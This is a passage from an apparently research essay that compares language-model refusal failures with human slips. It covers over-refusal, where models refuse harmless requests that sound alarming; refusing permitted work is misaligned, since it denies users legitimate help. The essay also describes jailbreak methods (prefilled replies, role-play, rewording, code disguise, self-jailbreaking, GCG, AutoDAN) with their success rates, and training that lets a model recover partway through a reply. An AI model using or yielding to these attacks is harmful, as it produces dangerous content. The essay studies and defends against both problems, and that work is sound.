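### Practice and shared steps

Training almost certainly gives language models far more practice at answering than at refusing, since most training text contains no refusals and most users ask for harmless things. Refusal also comes late in training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer also publishes its earlier stages. The internal direction that separates refused requests from answered ones in the finished model had a similarity of only 0.155 to its counterpart before safety training, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The model's representation of moral content had formed before safety training.

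But more practice at answering doesn't make it the default. Kwon's main model refused all 100 plainly harmful requests without a prefill, so the habit of answering never took over by itself. The best evidence that practice matters is probably self-jailbreaking, which appeared after extra training on harmless problems. However, that training changed more than a habit, because it also affected how the models reacted to a request before they began to reason.

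Shared steps are harder to find, because a refusal and an answer usually differ from the first word, whereas James's diner takes off a jacket whether dinner or bed comes next. A prefill puts the reply on the wrong course immediately. Claude 3.5 Haiku's restatement of the bomb request is a better example of a shared step, because a model could restate a request before either refusing or answering it.

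Refusing and complying sometimes share few steps even when a model reasons first, though a chain of reasoning should leave more room for them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse? (2025)* reports that in a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of reasoning largely determined whether it refused. Opening sentences that meant nearly the same thing led to different outcomes.

### Where a model could still turn back

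Kwon looked for a choice point by adding an artificial harm signal to Qwen2.5-1.5B's internal state at different places in its prefilled replies. Each test covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding the signal to the first half raised the refusal rate from about 3% to 42%, as much as adding it throughout. Adding it to the second half raised the rate to only 6%, even at twice the strength.

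This resembles the drive to the fish shop, where a reminder helps only before the turning. However, the signal had almost no effect when Kwon added it to the model's own words but not to the prefill. To restore refusal, Kwon had to change how the model represented words already in the reply, whereas a reminder can work without changing the driver's memory of the road already travelled.

### What could count as an intention?

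Norman equates an intention with the highest-level schema, and people can usually say what they meant to do. A model can also be asked, but its answer may be just plausible text. A more measurable proxy for its intention is whether the model still internally recognizes harm while its output complies.

This requires measuring whether a model recognizes harm separately from whether it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found different directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's internal state. Pushing the state along either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request. But when they asked the model whether such a request could cause harm, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from no to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at no. So a model can refuse a request that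 it still classifies as harmless, and perhaps answer one that it still classifies as harmful.

Let H be the reading from a probe trained to recognise harm. One could then define

persistence = (H_reply − H_harmless) / (H_harmful − H_harmless)

where H_reply is the reading while the model complies, and the other two are average readings for clearly harmless and clearly harmful cases at the same stage. A value near 1 means that the harm registers fully, and a value near 0 means that the model's state looks the way it does for a harmless request.

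In Kwon's data, the probe's reading at the end of the request averaged 0.975 for harmful requests that the model answered after a prefill, 0.966 for those it refused without one, and 0.055 for harmless requests. The formula gives about 1.01 for these averages. But this reading comes before the prefill, so it shows only that the model initially recognised the harm. Testing for a capture error requires readings from the reply, such as those that Chua and colleagues took over its first 32 tokens. Even then, the probe might be responding to harmful words in the text rather than to any assessment of them.

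Recognizing that a request is harmful is also different from intending to refuse it, just as knowing where the fish shop is differs from intending to go there. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control (2026)* describes a version of Google's Gemma whose internal state perfectly distinguished invented names from real ones, yet the model made up facts about most of the invented ones. A version of Llama declined to make up facts, although its detection signal was just as unrelated to its refusal signal as Gemma's was. A harm signal could likewise persist throughout a compliant reply without ever having influenced whether the model refused.

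The test therefore needs evidence that the signal affects what the model does, and Kwon provides some. With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the rest. In random pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm reading 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. In another test, adding the harm signal to prefilled replies raised refusals to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for random signals of the same size. Recognising harm seems to make this model more likely to refuse, but a strong prefill outweighs that effect.

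In OLMo-3, refusal depended on a narrow harm signal and was largely unaffected by the wider moral content that the model used to judge right and wrong. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, refusals fell from 25% to zero, but performance on moral judgements changed by only about two points. If this model has anything like an intention to refuse, that intention draws on much less moral content than its moral judgements do.

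### Sorting the failures

Refusal rates can't distinguish between two kinds of failure. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe (2026)* argues that a model may stop refusing because it still recognizes harm but doesn't act on that recognition, or because the recognition itself has degraded. Connecting recognition to refusal more effectively would help in the first case, and more or better safety data would help in the second. The researchers tried to tell the two apart with a probe but withdrew the attempt, which suggests that the persistence test may be difficult in practice.

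The most useful comparison comes from Chua and colleagues, who tried three kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B. Role-play framing left the harm signal strong at the end of the request but suppressed the refusal signal. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal, though oddly the refusal signal was active. Disguising the request as code suppressed both. During the reply, the harm signal was moderate for the request disguised as code and strong for the other two.

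The table uses these results and some earlier cases. The failure resembles a slip if recognition persists, and is closer to a mistake if recognition falls. If recognition arrives late, the model first misclassified the situation and then made a capture error by continuing the answer it had started.

| Case | Harm recognition at the request | Harm recognition during the reply | Nearest human error |
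|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play framing | Strong | Strong | Slip |
| Prefilled reply | Strong | Probably available, perhaps not in use | Slip, with reservations |
| Reworded request | Weak | Strong | Misreading, then capture |
| Haiku's disguised bomb request | Weak | Rises after a few words | Misreading, then brief capture and recovery |
| Request disguised as code | Weak | Moderate | Mistake, or a partial misreading |
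| Self-jailbreaking with an excuse | Strong | Falls after the excuse | Mistake |
| Harmless request that sounds harmful | Weak | Not measured; the model refuses | Capture by refusal |

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) could detect harm reliably at a marker they inserted partway through a reply, but much less reliably at the last word the model had written. This is part of the reason for the reservation about prefills. The refusal cliff is harder to classify, because the probe used to study it may have tracked harm, refusal or both.

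People misread familiar situations too. According to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because it is usually green at that point, and in well-practised tasks people accept a crude match to what they expect. Similarly, a model might answer a reworded harmful request because the request resembles the many harmless ones it has learned to answer.

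A small experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, shows why we can't place a case in the table from behaviour alone. Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that excused harmful requests, and the model answered 6 of 10 requests it had previously refused, or 5 of 10 on a repeat. An internal measure of refusal also shifted towards compliance, but the shift was just as large along about one in five random directions. The excuse may have changed the model's assessment, which would make this a mistake, or it may only have given the model a text to continue.

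If the categories are useful, different failures should respond to different remedies. Chua and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to activate its harm and refusal signals together. The attack success rate fell from 47% to 6% for reworded requests, but only from 35% to 29% for requests disguised as code, where the model had less recognition of harm to build on. This is the expected pattern, but ordinary refusal training cut the rate for reworded requests to 4.7%, so that improvement didn't depend on linking the signals. The main comparison also left out the role-play jailbreak, which would have been the clearest test.

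### When refusal is the habit

Capture can also cause the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles the harmful ones the model was trained to refuse. A standard example is asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

Kwon gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 480 requests, 120 for each combination of harmful or harmless content with alarming or plain wording. The model refused all the harmful requests. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests with alarming wording, compared with 8% of those with plain wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harm probe averaged 0.23 for the alarming harmless requests and 0.98 for the harmful ones. The model therefore often refused without a strong signal of harm.

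The 59% probably overstates the effect of wording, because the two groups of harmless requests came from different collections. In another small model, SmolLM2, the rate for harmless requests that sound alarming was only 12%. *Which Words a Model Fears (2026)* measures how much individual words contribute to refusal.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers (2026)* offers an explanation that closely resembles Norman's. The researchers removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful requests in the training data and kept the surrounding phrasing. In the models' internal states, harmless requests that the models wrongly refused were closer to this remaining text than harmless requests they answered. The models had apparently learned during safety training to associate refusal with ordinary phrasing that happened to appear in harmful requests.

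This matches a capture error better than most failed refusals do. The two kinds of request share features, refusal is the practised response to one of them, and nobody has tampered with the reply. The match is again weakest on intention, because a low harm reading suggests that the model had no good reason to refuse, which is not quite the same as intending to help.

### Pressing on with a bad approach

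Aviation may offer a better model of compliance that escalates over many turns than the fish-shop drive does. Crews sometimes continue with a plan after changing conditions have made it unsafe, which researchers call plan-continuation error. The psychologist Judith Orasanu and colleagues at NASA described the pattern in the late 1990s, after studying decisions that contributed to airline accidents.

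The best-known figures concern landings. An approach is unstable if the aircraft's speed, rate of descent or configuration is outside set limits at a certain height. Airline policy then generally requires the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) that crews did this in only about 3% of unstable approaches. If 3.5% of approaches are unstable, crews would go around in roughly 10 of the 350 unstable approaches in every 10,000. Most of the rest still end in a safe landing, so crews learn from experience that continuing usually works.

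These pilots are paying attention to the task and doing what they intend, which is to land. In Reason's terms, their error is closer to a mistake than a slip, because they failed to revise a plan that was sound when they made it.

Similarly, in an escalating conversation, helping is the right plan at the start, and each new request differs only a little from the one before. Plan continuation predicts that a warning sign should count for less when it builds up gradually than when it is there from the beginning. The capture-error account doesn't predict this, because a capture error needs only a practised routine and a missed check. Li and colleagues found that models complied less when the same conversation was shortened or reordered, which fits plan continuation fairly well but also fits other explanations.

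The persistence test would only partly separate the two explanations. If recognition of harm faded over the conversation, capture would be a poor description. If recognition stayed high, either explanation could be right, since a flight crew can notice the warning signs and still decide to land.

Crews also have reasons to continue an approach, since going around burns fuel, delays passengers and adds work at a busy moment. A model loses nothing comparable by switching partway through a reply, so any tendency to continue would have to come from its training or from the text of the conversation.

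### Where the comparison breaks down

The most serious problem with treating a prefilled reply as a capture error is that someone else wrote the prefill, whereas the fish-shop driver misses the turning through his own habit. The driver would be in the model's position if someone had moved his car past the turning and given him a false memory of deciding to go home. Continuing home would then be reasonable.

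Norman's category of data-driven slips, in which something in the surroundings forces an action on the person, fits the outside influence better. One man, standing outside a room he was assigning to a visitor, rang the department secretary to report its number and dialled the room number instead of the secretary's. The comparison is still loose, because he could tell the number on the door from the number he meant to dial, whereas the model receives the prefill as part of its own reply.

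Jailbreaks without a prefill avoid this problem because the model writes the whole reply. The role-play case is therefore more plausibly a slip than the prefilled one, although someone else still designed the request to produce the error.

The fish-shop driver's kind of forgetting also doesn't occur in models, because the request remains in the context at every token and nothing there fades merely because time has passed.

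A model also isn't distracted by a worry or a conversation in the next room, as a person can be. *Attention Slipping (2025)* describes a different effect, in which models attend less to the unsafe part of a request as an attacker refines the surrounding text. This shift happens across successive versions of the prompt, not while the model is writing. It is also a response to the prompt's contents, whereas a distracted driver is responding to something unrelated to the route.

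The difference shows in how often the errors happen. Reason's diarists slipped about once a day, whereas Kwon's main model complied with nearly every harmful request that came with a prefill. Lapses of attention are occasional, so they don't explain a failure that happens almost every time.

### Competing training objectives

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early explanation of jailbreaks that needs no comparison with human habits. They argued that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and that a jailbreak can make these objectives conflict. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models.

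Some of Wei and colleagues' jailbreaks told the model to open its reply in a particular way, and others banned phrases that refusals normally contain. Either instruction looks harmless by itself, so the model's training favours obeying it. The researchers argued that once an answer has begun, training on text prediction strongly favours continuing over an abrupt reversal. But GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers when the required opening was a neutral greeting, and rules that encouraged apologies produced no harmful answers.

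This account predicts that a model can fail before it has written a word if refusing would mean disobeying an instruction, such as the ban on refusal phrases. Capture can't explain that failure, because no sequence is under way that could take over. The competing-objectives account also predicts that a model with stronger training in following instructions will be easier to make fail in this way, unless its safety training improves to match.

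Wei and colleagues proposed a separate reason why models answer disguised requests, which they called mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read many kinds of text, including codes and rare formats, but its safety training covers fewer of them. It can then understand a request well enough to answer it without treating it as harmful. Mismatched generalisation describes the code row of the table better than capture does.

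A conflict between objectives can't fully explain why prefills work, though, because they had about as strong an effect on Kwon's base model, which had no safety training.

### Plain inference

Perhaps the model is simply making a good prediction. In ordinary text, a reply that has started to help usually goes on helping, so a model that predicts text well should continue it. In terms of probability,

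odds of complying after the opening = odds before × P(opening | reply complies) / P(opening | reply refuses)

Suppose that refusal starts out 99 times as likely as compliance, and that the opening is 10,000 times as common in replies that comply as in refusals. Given that opening, the odds become about 100 to 1 in favour of complying. The model's prediction is reasonable, even though somebody planted the opening it is based on.

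Another of Kwon's tests supports this. The user asked for something harmful, but the prefill agreed to write about something harmless. None of the replies contained harmful instructions, and almost none were refusals. With the usual prefill, 47% contained harmful instructions. The model seems to have continued the particular text it was given rather than become generally compliant.

Inference also predicts that a planted refusal will hold as firmly as a planted answer if the two openings are equally strong evidence of what comes next, even when the model has had much more practice at answering. Capture predicts that the more practised routine will win more often. Lyu and colleagues make a similarly symmetrical assumption about base models. In GPT-OSS-20B, inserted reasoning that made harmless requests look sinister led to refusal in all 7 cases. These results lean towards inference, but nobody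 matched the openings for strength, so they can't rule out a bias towards the more practised response.

The two accounts overlap. Botvinick and Plaut's tea-making network was also a predictor, and it slipped towards the more practised task. The formula can account for practice in the odds before the opening. But noise had corrupted the network's record of its task, while a model with a prefill has an accurate record of a misleading text.

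The inference and capture accounts make different predictions if practice changes while the evidence stays the same. Suppose one of two copies of a model gets far more training on harmless answers, with no change in how often any given opening of a reply to a harmful request leads to refusal. A pure inference account predicts that both copies will fail equally often after a prefill, whereas capture predicts that the copy with more practice at answering will fail more often.

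## How do people notice a slip and stop partway?

People catch many of their slips before finishing them. One person in Norman's collection stopped just before pouring tea into an empty tomato can that stood beside the cup. A student at a salad bar, with croutons in one hand and money in the other, put a five-dollar bill in their mouth and tasted it before stopping. A model that recovers partway through a harmful reply does something similar, at least from the outside.

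### Why catching a slip suggests a monitor

Norman argued that if people can start a slip and then catch it, they must have a mechanism that monitors behaviour, separate from the one that selects and carries out actions. The process that selected the wrong action contains nothing to mark it as wrong, so catching the slip requires comparing what the person expected with what is happening.

The argument is not conclusive. In Hardwick and colleagues' model of habits, the intended response becomes ready a little later than the habitual one and replaces it. If the habitual action had already begun by then, the person would seem to catch a slip even though no comparison had taken place. This could explain a very quick switch to the intended action. It is less likely to explain the case of the student, who presumably stopped because of the taste.

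A monitor also cannot easily compare intentions with movements, because the two are described at different levels. A driver who intends to go home turns right by moving the right hand down and the left hand up, and nothing about these movements shows whether they lead home. Norman therefore assumed that there are many monitors, each comparing intention and action at its own level. In speech, one might check pitch and loudness, another the choice of words, and another the meaning.

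This would explain how someone can check an action carefully and still miss that it is the wrong one. A van driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror asked them to adjust the window. They went through several frustrating rounds of the passenger asking what the driver meant and the driver repeating the request. Norman suggests that the driver was checking whether the word "window" came out properly, but not whether it was the right word.

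If people catch slips by comparing their actions with their intentions, they should be worse at catching mistakes, because in a mistake the action matches the intention. This seems to be true of pilots, who have more trouble detecting their mistakes and memory lapses than their slips, and air traffic controllers usually have to intervene.

### Three ways to find out

In *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), the psychologist Abigail Sellen examined how people had noticed nearly 600 slips and mistakes recorded in a diary study. Sellen sorted the ways of noticing into three broad groups.

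In action-based detection, people notice that the action itself is wrong, as the tea-pourer did. In outcome-based detection, they notice a result they didn't expect. One of Norman's informants poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and discovered the error only when they wanted coffee and saw the remains of the juice. In the third group, detection through limiting functions, something prevents the person from going any further. A simple example would be the typist in Norman's collection who tried to push the carriage of a typewriter that had no movable carriage.

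Blavier, Rouy and colleagues emphasise in *Prospective issues for error detection* that intention is central to the distinction between the first two groups. To see that an action is wrong, people have to remember what they meant to do, and to see that an outcome is wrong, what they meant to achieve. With a limiting function, people need to remember less, because the carriage won't move whether or not the typist remembers anything.

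Sellen's groups describe how people notice errors but can't show how often they notice them, because the diaries leave out any errors people missed.

### A race between responding and stopping

Diaries also can't show how quickly people can stop, because they don't record exactly when someone noticed the slip. In laboratory studies, researchers avoid this problem by signalling when to stop. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method, the stop-signal task. People see an arrow pointing left or right and press the matching key as fast as they can. On about a quarter of trials, a cross replaces the arrow after a short delay, and they must try not to press. The delay gets longer after each successful stop and shorter after each failure, until people fail about half the time.

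A successful stop leaves nothing to time, so researchers have to infer how long stopping takes. In 1984, Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed treating the task as a race between two independent processes. The arrow starts one process, which ends in a key press. The cross starts the other, which cancels the press if it finishes first. *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* gives the resulting rule, which amounts to

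P(failing to stop) = P(response time < signal delay + stopping time)

Suppose someone's response times follow a bell curve with an average of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, and stopping takes 200 milliseconds. If the stop signal comes at 250 milliseconds, the stop process finishes at 450. About 31% of responses are faster than that, so they happen anyway. If the signal comes at 350 milliseconds, the stop process finishes at 550, and about 69% of responses happen anyway. With a signal at 300 milliseconds, exactly half do, and researchers can subtract 300 from the average response time of 500 to get the stopping time of 200 milliseconds.

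The responses that escape are the fast ones. In this example, those that escape the signal at 250 milliseconds take about 386 milliseconds on average. Verbruggen and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a person's escaped responses are slower on average than their ordinary ones. If they are, the race model doesn't fit and researchers shouldn't use it to estimate a stopping time.

In the model, practice could also make an action harder to stop without weakening the ability to stop. If practice cuts the average response time to 400 milliseconds and stopping still takes 200, a stop signal at 250 milliseconds fails 69% of the time instead of 31%. Stopping time does seem to stay about the same with practice. Forty people who trained for three hours on a key-pressing task became faster, and about half could eventually do it while counting spoken letters without slowing down, but their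 stopping times didn't change. With so few people, only a large change was likely to show up, and three hours is very little practice compared with years of driving home.

Some failures to stop have nothing to do with speed. When the cross appears at the same moment as the arrow, people should nearly always be able to stop, but sometimes they press the key anyway. Verbruggen and colleagues call these trigger failures, because the stop process apparently never started. On any single trial, a stop that came too late looks the same as one that never started. Chua and colleagues measured refusal signals in a model that went on complying, and those signals could similarly have been too late or too weak.

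The assumption that the two processes are independent is also doubtful. *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* reports that people's stopping depends on how easily they can tell the original stimuli apart. People who expect a stop signal also tend to slow down and wait for it, so researchers use the signal on only a minority of trials.

Movements that people start for themselves have a similar limit. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes a study in which people could cancel such a movement if the stop signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. If it came later, they moved anyway, although the point of no return probably varied between attempts.

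### Stopping in the middle of a word

A model's reply is a long sequence of small steps, so typing is a closer comparison than a single key press, which is over almost as soon as it begins. In 1982, Logan asked experienced typists to type words or sentences and to stop when they heard a tone or saw the display change.

Logan found that typists usually held back the last letter of a word when signaled to stop, and that the number of letters they typed after the signal didn't depend on how many were left. If they had launched each word as a single unit, they would have finished any word they had started, typing more letters after the signal when more of the word remained.

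Typists usually typed only one or two more letters before stopping, about as many as the race model would predict. Salthouse (1985) tested 29 typists with a wide range of skill and found a typical gap of 174 milliseconds between keystrokes in normal typing. If stopping takes 200 to 300 milliseconds, a typist working at that speed will make one or two more keystrokes.

The exception was that people typing sentences tended to finish the word "the" even after the signal to stop. Typists have written "the" so often that it may have become a single unit for them, which would make it the closest thing in typing to an action that runs to completion once started.

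Typists can stop this quickly even though they read well ahead. When Salthouse made the text disappear without warning, they could still type about 13 more characters. But surrounding letters affected a keystroke's timing over a range of only about two characters, which Salthouse attributed to the number of movements a typist holds ready at once. Typists can evidently still cancel most of what they have read but not yet typed.

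In the bomb reply, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku was almost certain to continue to the end of the clause or sentence after the first specific detail. The typing results suggest that producing a sequence one small unit at a time doesn't make this unavoidable. However, the typists had an unmistakable signal to stop, while Haiku had to detect the problem itself.

### How speakers interrupt themselves

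Speakers usually have to detect their own errors too, so their corrections show both noticing and stopping. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 self-repairs by 53 Dutch speakers. Each speaker described patterns of coloured dots well enough for a listener to draw them from the recording. A typical repair, translated, is "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue". The speaker says a wrong word, carries on for three syllables, hesitates, then goes back and corrects it.

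Levelt proposed that speakers monitor themselves with the same system they use to understand other people. They interpret what they have said, or are about to say, and compare that with the message they intended. This would solve Norman's problem of levels, because comprehension turns the sounds back into a meaning. A language model also processes its own reply as it does the user's request. Haiku could respond to the meaning of the dangerous word only after writing it.

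About a quarter of the repairs contained only a hesitation or a repeated word, as in "then right, uh, grey". Levelt took many of these as a sign that people check their speech before it comes out, but it is almost impossible to tell what the speaker had noticed, or whether anything was wrong.

Levelt tested what he called the Main Interruption Rule, the idea that speakers break off as soon as they notice something to correct. If speakers follow it, they should stop wherever they happen to be, and they often did stop in odd places. In 67 of the 172 repairs that broke off inside a word, the fragment couldn't have been a Dutch word.

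Still, speakers stopped inside words less often than chance would suggest. When they stopped during or right after the word that needed repair, they cut it short in 142 of 542 cases (26%). When they stopped later, they cut a word short in 30 of 235 cases (13%). They broke off the problem word in 23% of repairs to errors, compared with 7% of repairs to words that were correct but not quite suitable, such as "spot" where "disc" would be more precise. Levelt proposed that breaking off a word signals to the listener that the word is wrong, so speakers avoid breaking off correct words.

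Speakers also tended to stop at the ends of phrases. They may have finished the phrase after noticing the error, or been more likely to notice errors there. If they were finishing phrases, late interruptions should fall at phrase endings more often than immediate ones. Levelt found the opposite, with 66% of late interruptions and 74% of immediate ones falling at phrase endings, although chance could explain the difference.

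Levelt then counted all the wrong colour names in the recordings, corrected or not. Speakers corrected about 15% of the errors furthest from the end of a phrase and 57% of those at the very end. Levelt concluded that people pay more attention to their own speech as a phrase ends. This is loosely similar to Haiku's switch to refusing at the end of a sentence. But speakers may also have noticed more errors at the end of phrases because the words there were more important. A colour name at the end was often the main word, as in "to yellow", while one in the middle was usually an adjective, as in "to the yellow dot".

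### Waiting until the correction is ready

The Main Interruption Rule implies that speakers who finish a wrong word haven't yet noticed that it is wrong. Later research suggests that they sometimes have noticed but keep talking.

*How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking* (2008) analysed 448 repairs and measured the time between the speaker stopping and starting the correction. Some repairs were minor, such as changing a single sound, and others were major, such as starting the sentence again. Major repairs should take longer to prepare, so if speakers stopped as soon as they noticed a problem, the gap should be longer before major repairs. The researchers concluded that speakers instead stop when they are ready to produce the correction, putting fluency ahead of accuracy even though this means saying more of something they know to be wrong.

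Speakers also begin many corrections without a pause, so they must have prepared them while still talking. *Error Monitoring in Speech Production* (2001) describes a computer model of Levelt's theory that allows for this by having speakers plan the interruption and the repair at the same time. Under a strict reading of Levelt's rule, people would stop first and then work out what to say.

Speakers break off long wrong words more often than short ones, which fits both accounts. A long word gives the speaker more time to notice the error before the word ends, consistent with Levelt's rule, but also more time to prepare a correction.

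The typists could stop without having anything else to type, so people don't always need a replacement before they can stop. Stopping abruptly probably causes more trouble in conversation than in a laboratory typing task, because a speaker who stops with nothing else ready to say leaves the listener waiting and may lose the turn to speak.

### What people miss and what listeners catch

Speakers in Levelt's experiment left 254 of 472 wrong colour names (54%) uncorrected, even though they knew that somebody would have to draw the pattern from their words. Some of these may not have been failures of monitoring. A speaker who mistook orange for red would have said what they meant to say, and others may have noticed an error but not bothered to correct it.

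Omitted actions are harder to detect than wrong ones. According to Norman, if someone forgets both an action and the intention behind it, little alerts them or an onlooker to the error. Someone who forgets to post a letter, for example, goes home as usual. One of Norman's informants thought of asking a companion to make more coffee, never said it aloud, and later complained that there was none.

Other people catch some slips that the speaker misses. In an introduction to how people deal with trouble in conversation, Albert and De Ruiter describe repair as something participants do for problems of speaking, hearing and understanding. In one of Norman's examples, a speaker said, "We're not very good at badminton anymore," meaning table tennis. The listener asked "What?", and the speaker repeated "Badminton". The speaker noticed the error only when the listener repeated the word as a question.

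Speakers don't always accept a listener's correction at once. Someone telling a story about water skiing said that another car had almost hit the skier, when they meant another boat. They didn't believe the listener who pointed this out until a second listener agreed.

Listeners can also keep a speaker from noticing an error by responding to what the speaker meant. Norman describes someone who saw a companion cutting loose threads with a special pair of hair scissors and objected, "That's a hair comb." The companion understood the objection, with only a vague feeling that something was wrong, and apologised and fetched another pair. The speaker realised a minute or two later that they had said the wrong word.

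## Can a model be trained to recover partway through a reply?

Models occasionally stop partway through an error and correct it without being trained to, much as Norman's tea-pourer stopped before filling the tomato can. Since 2024, researchers have trained models to recover far more often after they start to comply with a harmful request. The training works best on the kinds of harmful start it included, and less well when the request is disguised.

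### Restarts that nobody trained

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic and counted how often the models got back on topic. They asked five models 38 ordinary "explain how" questions. At every token of the reply, they used activation steering to strengthen a feature in the model's internal state that was unrelated to the question.

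In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked about calculating probability while being steered with a feature for positions of the human body. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics.

A judge model split each reply wherever the model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 replies. In about half of those, or 3.8% of all replies, the last attempt was better than the first. None of the four smaller models reached 1%. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 replies generated without steering, so the restarts weren't just a habit of writing "wait". The count misses replies that drift back to the question without explicitly starting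 again.

A model might restart because it detects the interference with its internal state, or only because it reads what it has written. McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic beginnings from steered replies and gave them as prefills to the same model with the steering off. The model still usually didn't restart, but it did so in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading the text is evidently enough to trigger a correction, as in Levelt's theory that speakers monitor themselves by understanding their own speech.

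The researchers used a second control to test whether the model stays on topic after a restart only because it continues the relevant words it has already written. In 447 cases, they scored three pieces of text for relevance, all written under steering. Text with nothing before it scored 8.7, text that followed an on-topic passage scored 30.4, and the model's actual text after a correction scored 54.5. Ordinary continuation therefore explains roughly half of the improvement. The other half might come from a process that resists the steering, or the wording of a correction might be a stronger cue than a generic on-topic passage.

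McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in the corrections. They compared answers paired with the right question to answers shuffled onto the wrong one, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Setting these to zero cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity produced no reduction. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but about three quarters of the restarts happened without them. Only about half of the features were more active on off-topic text, and the rest were less active, so they don't look much like the single monitor that Norman's argument might suggest.

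The model could correct itself more often than it normally did. When the researchers instructed it to stop and get back on track if it went off topic, the share of replies with a restart rose to 31.7%, and the share with a successful restart rose to 14.8%.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on replies that start off topic, admit the error and then answer properly. The more of these the training data contained, the more often the model restarted, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. This was one small model, and the steering may have limited how good any correction could be. Still, the model apparently learned to produce corrections without getting better at them, which is a reason to be careful with safety tests that count a stock phrase of refusal as a recovery.

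McKenzie and colleagues did not steer models towards harmful content, so the 3.8% is not an estimate of how often a model would abandon a harmful reply.

### Recognising an error without correcting it

Models often recognise an error when asked about it separately, even though they didn't correct it while writing. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) described models that committed to a wrong answer and then made further false claims to support it. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, identified 87% of its own mistakes when shown them separately.

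*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested for a similar failure by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, fourteen models failed to correct nearly two thirds of the errors in their own replies that they could correct in a user's message, which Tsui called the self-correction blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of these failures, so the models could evidently make the corrections. Tsui suggested that the blind spot arises because training examples written by people rarely show someone making an error and then fixing it. Qi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why models don't recover from harmful openings.

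The same gap appears with harmful replies. In tests by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, Gemma-2-9b-it refused at most 1.3% of the time after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. When asked whether its reply so far was harmful, it flagged 95% to 99% of the same replies. The model can already identify harm, at least in plain cases like these, so a training method has to make it act on that ability while it is still writing.

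### Refusals after harmful openings

In 2024, Qi and colleagues tried the most direct remedy for the gap they had identified, which was to write the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. The training minimised

loss = − α log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − (1 − α) log p(y | x′)

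The second term covers harmless requests x′, for which y is the answer the model gave before this training, and discourages the model from changing how it handles them. The researchers set α to 0.2. In half of the safety examples k was zero, so the example was an ordinary refusal, and in the rest k ranged from 1 to 100.

The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model isn't trained to write them. The examples read strangely because the harmful answer stops wherever it was cut and the refusal begins with no transition.

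The training worked well on harmful openings. When the reply began with 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training also helped against attacks that were not in the training data, though less evenly. One of these, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. Its success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another.

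Retraining seemed to make the model only slightly less useful. A judge preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, and preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time.

In a later, harder test, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues gave 500 tokens of a harmful answer, compared with the 100 that Qi and colleagues had used, to a version of Gemma-2-9b-it trained in this way. The retrained model refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the original, but it still often continued the harmful answer. The training gave no protection against AutoDAN, an automated attack that rewrites whole jailbreak prompts in fluent language. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time against the retrained Gemma and 92% against the original.

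The protection was also easy to lose. After 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the refusal rate following a 100-token opening fell from 90% to 10%. Developers often adapt models with this kind of training, so the protection may be gone before anyone uses the model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes a way to restore it afterwards, using the same base-favoured tokens as Bach and colleagues. The method did better than existing ones, but prefills still succeeded 44.5% of the time.

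Evidence on false stops, where a model interrupts a harmless reply, is mixed. The retrained Gemma refused 12.8% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 14.0% before retraining. The same researchers found that better protection in Llama-2 came with more refusals of harmless requests.

None of this training removes harmful text already in the reply. This matters little after a prefill, because the attacker wrote that text. If the model wrote it, the user can read everything up to the refusal.

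### A refusal from any position

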